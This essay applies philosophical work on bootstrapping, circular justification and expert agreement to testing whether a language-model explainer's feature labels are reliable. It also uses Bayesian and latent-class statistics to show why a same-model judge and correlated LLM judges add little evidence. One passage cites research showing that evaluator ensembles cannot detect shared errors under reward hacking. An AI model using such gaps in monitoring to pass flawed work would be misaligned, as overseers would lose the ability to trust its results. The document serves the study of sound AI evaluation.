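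Peter Klein objected that the conclusion only denies a particular combination of facts about the table and the lights, and is not about how reliable Cohen's eyesight is. In *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, Melchior answers this by adding a premise about what the source reported. Suppose a tenant's thermometer reads 73 degrees. She believes on that basis that the temperature is 73, and she also believes that the thermometer reads 73. From these two beliefs she can deduce that the landlord has not rigged the thermometer to give her a false reading of 73. This conclusion is clearly about the thermometer, and she reached it without checking the thermometer for tampering.

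### The price of asking for proof first

The strengthened KR principle would rule out the reasoning of Roxanne, Cohen and the tenant. Roxanne could not know from her gauge that the tank is full until she had an independent reason to think the gauge reliable. But the principle applies to every source, including eyesight and memory.

Alston noted that anyone who supports one source with another eventually has to reuse a source. He thought this ruled out only fully reflective justification. Under the strengthened principle, it rules out all knowledge if people can learn that a source is reliable only by checking some of the beliefs it gives them. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, which goes back to the ancient sceptics.

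Wright (2011), in *Frictional Coherentism*, describes a dilemma. If we must know that our sources are reliable before they can give us knowledge, it is hard to see how we could ever learn that they are. If we don't need to know this first, it seems that we can bootstrap, using a source's own reports to establish its reliability. Altschul adds that the demand for prior justification is too intellectual. A young child who sees a red cube in front of her surely knows it is there, even if she is too young to have any opinion about whether her eyes are reliable.

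Melchior argues that if we keep basic knowledge but forbid people to draw the suspicious conclusions, we have to give up closure. Cohen would then know that the table is red, and that a red table is not a white one under red lights, yet not know that this table isn't a white one under red lights. Philosophers call statements of this sort "abominable conjunctions". Melchior concludes that we have to accept easy knowledge, failures of closure or scepticism.

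The debate continues. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) finds something deeply problematic about using a method to certify itself, but also asks why a legitimate method shouldn't be able to do so.

The choice is much easier for fuel gauges. A driver can refuse to trust an untested gauge and still trust her eyes, which she needs to check the fuel level with a dipstick. The same is true of an explainer if a researcher can test its labels on the subject model.

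### Ten labels

Suppose a researcher picks ten features at random. For each feature, the explainer reads the twenty texts that activate it most and writes a label. The researcher then opens a new session with the same model, now acting as the judge, and asks whether each label is correct, given the same twenty texts. The judge approves all ten, and she reports that the explainer was right 10 out of 10 times.

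Her reasoning matches Roxanne's step by step:

| Step | Roxanne | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the report | The gauge reads "F". | The explainer's label for feature 1 is "requests for medical advice". |
| 2. Believe it on the source's word | The tank is full. | Feature 1 responds to requests for medical advice, because the same model has approved the label. |
| 3. Combine the two | The reading matches the tank. | Label 1 is correct. |
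| 4. Repeat | The readings matched on many other days. | Labels 2 to 10 are correct too. |
| 5. Generalise | The gauge is reliable. | The explainer is reliable. |

Roxanne and the researcher should both have used a different source at step 2. Roxanne learns about the tank only from the gauge, and the researcher learns about the feature only from the explaining model, without running the subject model on any new text.

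She might reply that she did use a different source, since the judge was a separate session. Melchior considers a similar move with two thermometers. He argues that if we could learn that two sources are reliable just from their reports, Roxanne could do the same with one gauge by counting the gauge on Monday and the gauge on Tuesday as two sources that support each other. Opening a new session with the same model is not much different.

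Suppose six of the ten features track topics and four track grammar, but the explainer labels all ten as tracking topics, so six labels are true and four are false. The judge reads the same texts, has the same bias toward topics, and approves all ten labels. It would presumably also have approved all ten if every label had been true.

If the researcher had tested a random sample of ten labels on the subject model and found them all true, even that small sample would have given her good reason to think that most of the explainer's labels are true. If fewer than 74% were true, a sample of ten would turn out entirely true less than one time in twenty. Her actual record of 10 out of 10 looks the same in a results table, but it only counts the judge's approvals. It doesn't support any such estimate, and it still wouldn't if the judge had approved 1,000 labels.

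Titelbaum's version without induction has a counterpart too. Suppose the researcher downloads a file of labels and knows that it is either in the right order or shifted by one row, which would put every label on the wrong feature. She reads that feature 501 is "spelling mistakes", so she believes that it responds to spelling mistakes and concludes that the label matches the feature. From this one match she infers that the file is not shifted, but the same reasoning would have led her to that conclusion even if it were.

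The red table has a counterpart in the feature that responds to questions addressed to "you" but that the explainer labels as medical:

1. The explainer's label for the feature is "requests for medical advice".
2. The feature tracks requests for medical advice.
3. If it does, it is not a feature for questions to "you" that merely looks medical because most of the texts came from a health forum.
4. So the sample did not mislead the explainer in this way.

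In texts from the health forum, a feature that responds to questions addressed to "you" would produce mostly medical examples, just as a white table would look red under red lights. This argument will not reassure someone who doubts the label because of where the texts came from.

Even if line 2 were true, the argument would show only that the sample had not led the explainer to a false label. The sample could still be unrepresentative, because an explainer can reach a true label by luck. In this case line 2 is false, so the researcher cannot know it to be true. Her conclusion is also false, and she has no way to discover this from her reasoning.

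### Where the comparison is weak

Vogel stipulates that Roxanne's gauge is reliable. Nobody can stipulate that the explainer is reliable, because that is what the researcher is trying to find out. A reliabilist can therefore give only a conditional verdict. If the explainer is reliable, the researcher's beliefs about the ten features are justified, and the reliabilist has to explain what is wrong with the conclusion she draws from them, just as with Roxanne's. If the explainer is unreliable, those beliefs are unjustified and the argument fails at step 2. The researcher cannot tell from her record which is the case, because she could get 10 out of 10 either way. Her case is so a weaker objection to reliabilism than Roxanne's, but she is worse off than Roxanne because her conclusion may be false.

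The meaning of "reliable" is also less clear for an explainer than for a gauge, which does only one job. The explainer in the example is right about all six topic features and wrong about all four grammar features, so its success rate could be 60%, 100% or 0%, depending on which labels we count. Philosophers call this kind of difficulty the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains that we can describe the process behind any belief more broadly or more narrowly, and that each description may have a different level of reliability. Vogel can avoid the problem by stipulating that the gauge is reliable, but a researcher with a mixed set of features has to decide which success rate matters for the label she is assessing.

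Roxanne will never find a mismatch, because she relies on the same dial for both the reading and her belief about what is in the tank. A second session with a model, however, might reject a label that was a slip in the first session. The researcher's record is therefore slightly better than Roxanne's, since it shows that the model's answers were consistent, and the second session may have caught some slips. It would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

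Finally, Roxanne has no reason to distrust her gauge, but a researcher may know of the explainer's failures, such as missed syntax. Most reliabilists would accept that this knowledge could be a defeater, which would make the researcher's belief in a label unjustified even if the explainer were reliable.

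## What exactly goes wrong in bootstrapping, if anything does?

Hardly anyone thinks a researcher can show that an explainer is reliable by collecting ten approvals from a second session of the same model. Philosophers disagree about why she can't, and what she should do next depends on who is right. If the problem is that the judge was bound to approve, she needs one that sometimes rejects explanations. But a stricter prompt won't help if the problem is that she trusted the model before she had any reason to. Some philosophers think circular reasoning is occasionally acceptable, and if they are right, she needs to know whether hers is.

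### A check that cannot fail

Titelbaum tells a story about a king who has heard that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The rumour comes from an unreliable source, so the king orders Giacomo to spend the evening telling the court about his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if he is a ladies' man and make up convincing ones if he isn't, and the penalty for disobedience is death. He talks for hours, and every story happens to be true.

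On some theories, the king is justified in believing each story because Giacomo is in fact a truthful source, and the king can then deduce that Giacomo is a ladies' man. Titelbaum thinks this is absurd. The king ordered favourable evidence, and he would have received it whatever the truth was.

Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. Someone who is about to investigate a claim is conducting one if, before she starts:

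1. She is not justified in believing the claim.
2. She knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification would never allow all three together, apart from a few special cases such as those involving memory loss. He finds the underlying idea in Karl Popper's view that we can test a theory only if it is falsifiable, and before that in Francis Bacon.

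Vogel had considered a similar complaint about Roxanne and her fuel gauge, and doubted it because a person's way of knowing that she is conscious is surely reliable, even though she could never learn from it that she isn't. Titelbaum replies that this example does not meet the first condition, because anyone who can know anything is already justified in believing that she is conscious and so never gains that justification by investigating.

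A researcher who knows that her judge approves whatever the explainer writes is in the same position as the king. Real judges reject some labels, so her investigation of the explainer's overall reliability may not be no-lose. But because the explainer and the judge are the same model, she may know that the judge shares any preference the explainer has for topics. The judge's approvals then could not have counted against the claim that the explainer has no such preference, so they can't support it either, even if the judge rejects many labels for other reasons.

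Whether an investigation counts as no-lose depends on what the researcher knows in advance. If she doesn't know that her judge approves everything, her investigation isn't no-lose, even though her ten approvals are no better as evidence than if she had known. This gap in the definition is smaller than it looks, because Titelbaum's target is theories of justification. A theory on which the uninformed researcher gains justification from her approvals would presumably also imply that a well-informed researcher does, which is absurd.

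Sceptics avoid no-lose investigations because they hold that nobody is ever justified. People who reject closure also avoid them, as does Wright, who holds that we are entitled from the start to trust basic sources such as perception. The remaining option is to hold that a person who lacks justification can always tell that she lacks it. On that view, if Giacomo were not a ladies' man, the king would notice that the stories had given him no justification. Since he knows that they would have given him some if the rumour were true, he could infer that it was false, so the investigation could have counted against the rumour. Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either closure or externalism.

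### Random and systematic errors

The king would have believed the rumour even if it had been false. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick thought such a belief cannot be knowledge. According to their sensitivity condition, a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trusting a guru because he says he is reliable. The sensitivity condition seems to explain what is wrong with this, since an unreliable guru would also say he is reliable.

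Goldman complicated this explanation in 1999 by asking what an unreliable source would be like. If our eyes were unreliable at random, they would give us many inconsistent beliefs, and we would soon stop trusting them. Our belief that they are reliable might therefore be sensitive after all. But a source can also be wrong in the same way every time. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his colour vision with coloured cards when red things always look green to him. He would look at a red card, believe that it was green and record a match. He concedes that the test is some evidence that the colours didn't seem to change from one moment to the next, as they might have.

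The researcher's ten approvals are limited evidence in the same way. A judge that tossed a coin for each label would approve ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so the approvals are evidence against random answers but not against a repeated mistake.

Whether her belief is sensitive therefore depends on how the explainer would have gone wrong if it had been unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that systematic error may be the more realistic alternative even for eyesight. There is some direct evidence of systematic error in explainers, since the missed syntax that Kim and colleagues describe recurs. If systematic error is the alternative that matters, the approvals would not have let her know that the explainer was reliable, even if all ten labels had been true.

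Sensitivity has lost favour as a general condition on knowledge because it conflicts with closure and rules out ordinary inductive knowledge. For example, someone who leaves ice cubes in the sun on a hot day and goes indoors for a few hours knows that they have melted, but she would still believe this if they somehow hadn't. A researcher can still ask what her results would have looked like if the explainer had been biased, without making sensitivity a condition on knowledge.

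### Which step is at fault?

Vogel and Jonathan Weisberg both look for a step that the bootstrapper is not allowed to take. In 2008, Vogel proposed a ban on rule-circular reasoning, which Cohen quotes. Under this ban, nobody can become justified in believing that a rule is reliable by applying that rule, either to reach that belief directly or to reach another belief that supports it. The researcher's rule is roughly "believe a label if this model approves it". She applies it ten times and then concludes that the rule is reliable, so Vogel's ban applies to her.

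The ban also covers reasoning that some people accept, such as Braithwaite's inductive defence of induction. It may be too narrow in another respect, because a researcher who gets her approvals from another company's model is arguably using a different rule.

Weisberg's "No Feedback" principle (2010) looks at what the original evidence supports. Suppose someone draws an intermediate conclusion from some evidence, then uses that conclusion to support a further claim. In Cohen's simplified version of the principle, the last step fails if the evidence does not support the further claim by itself. Roxanne's evidence is a list of dial readings, such as full, a quarter and a half. The list does not show that the gauge is accurate, and adding beliefs about the tank that she copied from the list does not change that.

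The researcher can therefore test her evidence by setting aside everything she believed on the model's word. That leaves ten labels and ten approvals, which show that the model agreed with itself. Any stronger conclusion would need further evidence. If the judge came from another company, she would still have to ask how much the approvals support on their own.

Cohen thinks that neither principle works. He imagines an oracle who tells him that if his colour vision is ever right a certain number of times in a row, it is reliable. He "confirms" the colours of that many cards by looking at them, and deduces that his colour vision is reliable. This reasoning is no better than generalising from the same cards. If Vogel and Weisberg forbid the deduction, they have to reject closure, since Cohen could know both premises of a valid argument without being able to know its conclusion. If they forbid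 only the generalisation, they still allow the deduction.

He also finds it odd that Vogel would let someone use a rule to establish its own perfect record but not its reliability. If we take Vogel's ban literally, it also forbids using the rule to establish the perfect record, because that record supports the conclusion that the rule is reliable. Nobody could then learn a card's colour from how it looks, so the ban would undermine the basic knowledge it was meant to save.

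Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, makes a related point. Suppose Roxanne's gauge has five possible readings and she reads it on ten days. A gauge that gave random readings would have about a one in ten million chance of being right on all ten days. So if she is justified in believing that it made no errors, she can hardly remain neutral about whether it is reliable. Any objection to her reasoning therefore has to target a step before the final inference to reliability.

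Barnett thinks people should not believe a questionable source about anything, so using one to assess itself is not especially bad. On his view, the researcher already goes wrong at label 1, when she relies on the model's approval of the label to conclude that the feature responds to requests for medical advice. She would have made the same mistake if she had only wanted to know about that feature and had never intended to assess the explainer.

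A researcher can also make a smaller version of this mistake. Barnett describes Alice, who meets someone on an island where everybody either always tells the truth or always says what is false. She has no idea which kind of person he is or whether it will rain. He says that it will. Alice does not quite believe him, but she becomes slightly more confident that it will rain, and therefore slightly more confident that he tells the truth. Her confidence should not have changed, because her evidence favoured neither possibility. A researcher who becomes only a little more confident with each label that is approved may think she is being cautious, but she can end up as badly misled as one who believes every label.

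Barnett's diagnosis is close to the strengthened KR principle, so it raises the same sceptical problem when applied to perception or memory. The diagnosis is easier to accept for explainers, because researchers have other ways to test them.

Weisberg thinks a prior test does not protect against bootstrapping. Suppose a researcher has checked a random sample by hand and found that about 75% of the explainer's labels are true. She then accepts ten new labels without checking them, counts them as ten successes and concludes that the explainer's accuracy is much higher than 75%. Cohen replies that, given her earlier test, the researcher should not accept that all ten labels are true. If each label has a 75% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are true is only about 6%.

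Weisberg describes a subtler case. Starla knows that a newspaper is reliable. She reads its first sentence, believes it, and becomes very slightly more confident that the next one will be true. She isn't entitled to even this small gain, and Cohen agrees, but he thinks he can explain why without a new principle. Starla already knew before she opened the paper that its first sentence was probably true, so she learned only what the sentence was when she read it.

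Briesen defends a reliabilist answer that assesses the procedure as a whole. People can bootstrap with broken gauges as easily as with working ones, and they will conclude each time that the gauge is reliable. The procedure therefore often produces false beliefs, so a reliabilist can deny that it justifies anyone in believing its conclusion. Asking a model to approve its own labels has the same problem, since a laboratory that did this with twenty explainers, half of them poor, might well certify all twenty.

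Vogel had considered this answer and raised three objections. The first is that "bootstrapping" is only one of many descriptions of what Roxanne did, and under another description her method may be reliable. Briesen replies that this is the generality problem again, which reliabilists have to solve anyway. The second is the question of how a process could be unreliable when every step is reliable. Here Briesen follows Weisberg in faulting the inductive step. The third is that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic. Briesen thinks they need it only to show that our beliefs about the world are justified, not to reject the sceptic's argument that those beliefs are unjustified.

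### Support that was there already

Cohen's own solution is that every step in the reasoning is correct and that it still achieves nothing. He starts from the way people reason about suppositions. A father may know that rain would cancel the picnic and that the family will go either to the picnic or to the cinema. He can tell his son that if it rains they will go to the cinema, without any idea whether it will rain. Cohen thinks we can do the same with rules that usually work but have exceptions, including the rule that lets people believe that things have the colour they appear to have. Before he has looked at a card, he can reason:

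1. Suppose that the card looks red.
2. Then it is red.
3. So if the card looks red, it is red.

The same reasoning works for any other colour. So before he sees a single card, he already has some justification for thinking that his colour vision will be right. When he looks, he learns only which colour the card is. The track record can't add to his initial justification, because it depends on the same rule. Cohen says this explains the feeling that bootstrapping is merely "spinning one's wheels".

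This result is strange because whether things have the colours they appear to have depends on what the world is like, yet Cohen claims to have a reason to believe that they do without looking at the world. He admits that this has an air of pulling a rabbit out of a hat. But he thinks anyone who accepts rules with exceptions has to accept something similar, because such rules can always be applied to suppositions too.

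Van Cleve denies this in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* (2015). If the experience of a card looking red is what justifies a person in believing that it is red, she needs to have that experience. Someone who merely supposes that the card looks red isn't having it, so she has no justification for writing down the second line.

Van Cleve's main illustration comes from Descartes, who held that whatever we clearly and distinctly perceive is certain. An atheist could be certain of a theorem in geometry while he clearly perceived it, but not later, when he only remembered having clearly perceived it. Descartes thought that he himself was better off, since he had used the existence of God to prove that clear perceptions are always true. If Cohen were right, the atheist could reach the same conclusion in three steps. He would suppose that he clearly perceives something,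 infer that it is true, and conclude that whatever he clearly perceives is true. Van Cleve thinks Descartes would have been right to object.

Van Cleve also suspects that Cohen's position is inconsistent. Cohen holds that the look of the card is enough to justify a belief about its colour, unless there is reason for doubt. He also holds that nobody is justified in that belief without prior justification for trusting her colour vision. But if the look of the card is enough, nothing further should be necessary.

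The researcher can't use Cohen's solution, whoever wins this argument. Cohen says the rule about colours is correct because it is a necessary truth about what is rational. That is somewhat plausible for eyesight, but nobody would say it about a rule for believing whatever GPT-4 writes. She needs independent grounds for trusting the explainer to be justified in believing label 1, and the ten approvals add nothing to those grounds.

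### In defence of circular support

In "Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?" (2003), Van Cleve argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and he preferred easy knowledge to that. Titelbaum grants that someone who isn't very attached to banning bootstrapping might accept this trade, but his objection to no-lose investigations is more fundamental. Nobody has to choose between easy knowledge and scepticism about explainers, just as nobody has to for fuel gauges.

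Ernest Sosa tried to soften the choice by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's sources and why they are reliable. A person could start with animal knowledge of trees and tables, use it to learn that her senses are reliable, and so gain reflective knowledge of both the objects and her senses' reliability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen and Van Cleve both object that this still makes knowledge of reliability too easy to get. Roxanne's track record would give her animal knowledge that her gauge is reliable, and adding that belief to her others would make her view coherent.

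Coherence is a particularly weak test for explainers. A report with ten labels, an approval for each, and the conclusion that the explainer is reliable would be perfectly coherent even if four of the labels were wrong.

Peter Markie holds that circular arguments fail only as a means of persuasion. Like Alston, he thinks that they can't persuade someone who doubts the source, but that the person giving the argument may still be justified. If Markie is right, the researcher can't use her argument to convince a sceptical colleague, but she might learn something from it herself if the explainer is in fact reliable. The usual objection is that Roxanne's reasoning seems worthless even though she isn't trying to persuade anyone and nobody has questioned her gauge.

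Michael Bergmann distinguished benign from malignant circularity in 2004. Circularity is malignant when a person doubts the source whose reliability she is arguing for. She doubts it if she believes it is unreliable or has considered the matter and suspended judgement. This doubt removes her justification for everything she believes on the basis of that source, so she can't regain it by reasoning from those beliefs. Bergmann thinks circular reasoning can be harmless without such doubt. For example, we might learn that our eyes are reliable partly by using them, if we had no serious doubt about them to begin with.

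This explains well why a suspect's own assurances do not clear him. But Roxanne is a problem for this explanation too. She does not doubt her gauge, because she has no view about it at all, so her circularity should be benign. In *Bootstrap and rollback*, Kallestrup (2012) examines several attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge and finds them inadequate. He thinks such arguments suffer from a more general form of epistemic circularity.

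### Testing a theory with its own help

Scientists often use a theory to test that same theory, and this is not considered cheating. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour approvingly called this "bootstrapping" in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), twenty years before Vogel wrote about Roxanne. Suppose a physicist wants to test whether a sample of gas obeys the law *PV* = *kT*, where *P* is pressure, *V* is volume and *T* is temperature. She does not know the constant *k*, so she measures the other three quantities once and calculates *k* from the law. She then heats the gas, measures again and checks whether the law still holds with the same *k*.

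She has relied on the law to test it, but the second set of measurements could have failed to fit it. If she had instead calculated a new *k* after every measurement, any results would have fitted the law and, like Roxanne, she would have tested nothing.

In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) use this older discussion against Weisberg. They think his blanket rejection of such reasoning is unwarranted and unwelcome, and they argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the objection to reliabilism.

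*Large-Scale Structure* (Norton 2020) is part of a project that defends circular support on a much larger scale. Norton holds that the parts of a mature science support one another, and that the circles this creates are harmless. One of his examples is the light that atoms emit, which physicists had sorted into separate series of spectral lines. Evidence about the structure of some series supported conclusions about others, and vice versa. This is circular, but physicists had measured the lines, and the series might not have fit together.

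A researcher can give an explainer a test of Glymour's kind. She shows it the twenty texts from a health forum that most strongly activate a feature, and it labels the feature "requests for medical advice". She then shows it the feature's twenty strongest examples from a home-repair forum. If the first label is right, the second should be much the same. But the feature actually responds to questions addressed to "you", so the second label will probably mention plumbing or plaster. Using only the explainer's labels and the subject model's activations, she has found a mistake that ten approvals from the explainer did not reveal.

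The test misses some errors. An explainer that wrote "requests for advice" both times would pass, even though the feature also fires on questions like "Did you see the match last night?", which are uncommon in both forums.

### Where the verdicts differ

All of these philosophers can agree that when the two labels conflict, they can't both be right, and the researcher can see that without trusting the explainer. Most can also agree that approvals from a judge that would approve any label give no support, whether because the investigation was no-lose, because the bare approvals show nothing, or because she should not have believed the judge in the first place. Van Cleve's 2003 view is the main exception, and even he could defend her only if the explainer were in fact reliable.

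They disagree about what she may conclude when the two labels match. Titelbaum does not object to her counting the match in the explainer's favour, since she might have found a conflict, and a follower of Glymour would call the test proper. Vogel and Bergmann think it matters whether she must believe either label to reach her conclusion. She can note that the labels match without believing them, but then she has learned only that they match. To conclude that the label is true, she needs a reason to think the explainer would not make the same mistake on both forums, and the explainer's own output is not enough to show this.

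For safety work, Bergmann's distinction matters more than the others. While an explainer is under safety review, the reviewers have not yet decided whether it is reliable. Bergmann counts suspended judgement as doubt, so his permissive case does not apply to them. On his view, they can't remove their doubt with the explainer's labels, however many of them the same model approves. An engineer who has never considered whether the explainer is reliable might still fall under the permissive case, but the reviewers can't return to that position by deciding to stop asking.

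## How far can agreement between models raise confidence?

Reviewers who have suspended judgement about an explainer may still wonder whether ten approvals from the judge should make them slightly more confident in it. The bootstrapping debate is mostly about whether a belief is justified or not, so it offers little help with small changes in confidence. Probability theory can handle such changes, provided the reviewers can say how often the judge would accept true labels and how often it would accept false ones.

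### Bayes' rule and the echoing judge

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Bayes' rule tells us how to revise the odds of a hypothesis *H* when we learn some evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) / P(not-*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) / P(not-*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not-*H*)

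The vertical bar means "given". The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true labels and 90% of false ones. When it accepts a label, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the label is true is 0.9/0.9, or 1. The ratio for the claim that the explainer is reliable is also 1, because the judge accepts 90% of the explainer's labels whether most of them are true or false. Multiplying by 1 a thousand times still gives 1, so a thousand acceptances, like a single one, provide no evidence for either claim.

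Rejections from this judge also provide no evidence, since their ratio is 0.1/0.1. Rejecting 100 labels out of 1,000 doesn't show that a judge can tell correct labels from incorrect ones, because an echoing judge with a 10% rejection rate would reject about as many.

### Ten acceptances

To see what a better judge could add, suppose a reliable explainer's labels are true 90% of the time and an unreliable one's are true 50% of the time. The researcher doesn't know which kind she has, so she starts with a probability of 0.5 that hers is reliable. Her judge is independent, meaning that its verdict on each label depends only on whether the label is true. It accepts true labels with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.2.

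If the explainer is reliable, the judge accepts a given label with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If the explainer is unreliable, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. One acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.55, or about 1.51, which raises her confidence that the explainer is reliable from 0.5 to about 0.60. Even learning for certain that the label was true would have given a ratio of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, because an unreliable explainer still writes true labels half the time.

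If the acceptances are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 1.51 ten times, or about 61 overall, and raise her confidence from 0.5 to about 0.98. With the echoing judge, her confidence would still be 0.5.

Usually she doesn't know which judge she has. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her judge is independent or an echo, whichever kind of explainer she has. The probability of ten acceptances is then the average of the two cases:

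| | Independent judge | Echoing judge | Even odds which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ten acceptances if the explainer is reliable | 0.155 | 0.349 | 0.252 |
| Probability of ten acceptances if it is unreliable | 0.0025 | 0.349 | 0.176 |
| Likelihood ratio | 61 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Confidence in the explainer afterwards | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Her confidence in the explainer rises only to about 0.59. The probability that the judge is an echo rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, so the ten acceptances are stronger evidence about the judge than about the explainer.

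Her confidence peaks at about 0.61 after five or six acceptances in a row, then falls to 0.55 after twenty and back to about 0.50 after fifty. An independent judge would accept only 83% of the labels even from a reliable explainer, so a long unbroken run of acceptances increasingly suggests that the judge is echoing the explainer. For the same reason, eight acceptances and two rejections would leave her confidence at about 0.64, higher than any unbroken run would.

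These figures depend on how often the echo accepts labels. If it accepted only 70% of them, a run of ten would be unusual for an echo too, and her confidence would rise to about 0.86. More generally, she has to consider how a worthless judge would have behaved before she can interpret a perfect score.

Judges that discriminate poorly fall between these extremes. If a judge accepts 90% of true labels and 80% of false ones, each acceptance has a ratio of about 1.13, and it takes around 90 acceptances to match ten from the independent judge. Many acceptances can make up for a weak judge, as long as its errors are independent and the researcher knows its acceptance rates.

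### When a second opinion adds nothing

The echo is one case of a more general result. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it should matter that more of the other experts side with one of them. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

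Let *X* be the fact that one expert believes *H*, and *Y* the fact that another does. The likelihood ratio for both together is

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*)

The first fraction measures what the novice learns from the original expert, and the second measures what the newcomer adds. A newcomer who blindly follows the expert always agrees, so the second fraction is 1/1. It is also 1 if the newcomer agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is just as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

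A newcomer's agreement adds something only if he is more likely to agree with the original expert when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The newcomer may reach his belief by a separate route, like another eyewitness, or he may start from the expert's reasons, look for objections the expert never considered, and agree only after answering them. A judge that runs "Can you recommend a plumber?" through the subject model has a separate way to check the medical label, but one that rereads the same twenty texts with the same tendency to notice topics has neither advantage.

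Goldman rejected John Pollock's suggestion that a novice may treat experts as independent until she has evidence that they aren't. He replied that people in the same field have often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. Independence is a poor default assumption for language models too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models made so many of the same mistakes that their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. In one set of 1,000 items, the nine were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, whereas unanimous independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

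In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Copied opinions can be informative in some circumstances. If a judge tested five explainers on the subject model and then always repeated the verdicts of the best one, its choice of that explainer would be evidence in the explainer's favour. A judge that repeats the verdicts of whichever explainer it is paired with provides no such evidence.

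### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In the example, the researcher knew that her independent judge accepts 90% of true labels and 20% of false ones. She would normally measure these rates by testing the judge on labels she already knows to be true or false. Statisticians have a method for estimating such rates without an answer key, and it seems to offer a way to calibrate judges from their verdicts alone.

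The method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives every item a hidden true answer and every observer a table of error rates, which lists how often that observer gives each response for each true answer. The software documentation of Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes the algorithm. It uses the current error rates to estimate how probable each answer is for each item, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

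A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three judges give correct verdicts with probabilities *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub>, whether the label is true or false, and that their mistakes are independent. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

*A*<sub>12</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>)

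This can be rearranged as

2*A*<sub>12</sub> − 1 = (2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

Each pair of judges gives one such equation, so three judges give three equations with three unknowns. (Two judges would give only one equation with two unknowns.) If every pair agrees on 82% of labels, the left-hand side is 0.64 each time, so 2*a* − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8 for all three judges. This means either each judge is right 90% of the time or each is right 10% of the time. The agreement data fit both answers equally well, so the researcher also has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

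That assumption is usually reasonable. The assumption of independence is much harder to defend, and if it is false, the method can count shared errors as accuracy. Suppose the three judges are good at telling whether a label fits the twenty strongest examples, which is not the same as telling whether it is true. Each is right about fit 90% of the time, and their errors about fit are independent. Any two judges again agree on 82% of labels, and the calculation again gives an accuracy of 90%, but this is their accuracy about fit. If whether a label fits matches whether it is true for only 70% of labels, each judge is right about truth with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%.

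In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this for judges that give numerical scores. They treat a score as the true quality of an answer plus the judge's error. If three judges all give a label 8 out of 10, the label's true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 and all three may have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is the disagreement between the judges. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting this shared error requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. Averaging over more judges doesn't remove it, because only the errors that differ from judge to judge cancel out.

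One kind of shared error can be detected without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models two claims, exactly one of which was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same falsehood. A researcher could do the same with labels by asking two judges whether a feature fires more strongly on questions than on statements, and then asking them the reverse.

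The number of such contradictions sets a minimum for how often two models are wrong together. But if both models accept one claim and reject its opposite, they are either both right or both wrong, and their answers don't show which. The data can therefore prove that two models share some errors, but can't prove that they share only a few. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could establish a minimum of only 11%. Shared errors are hardest to detect when models answer consistently, because those errors produce no contradictions.

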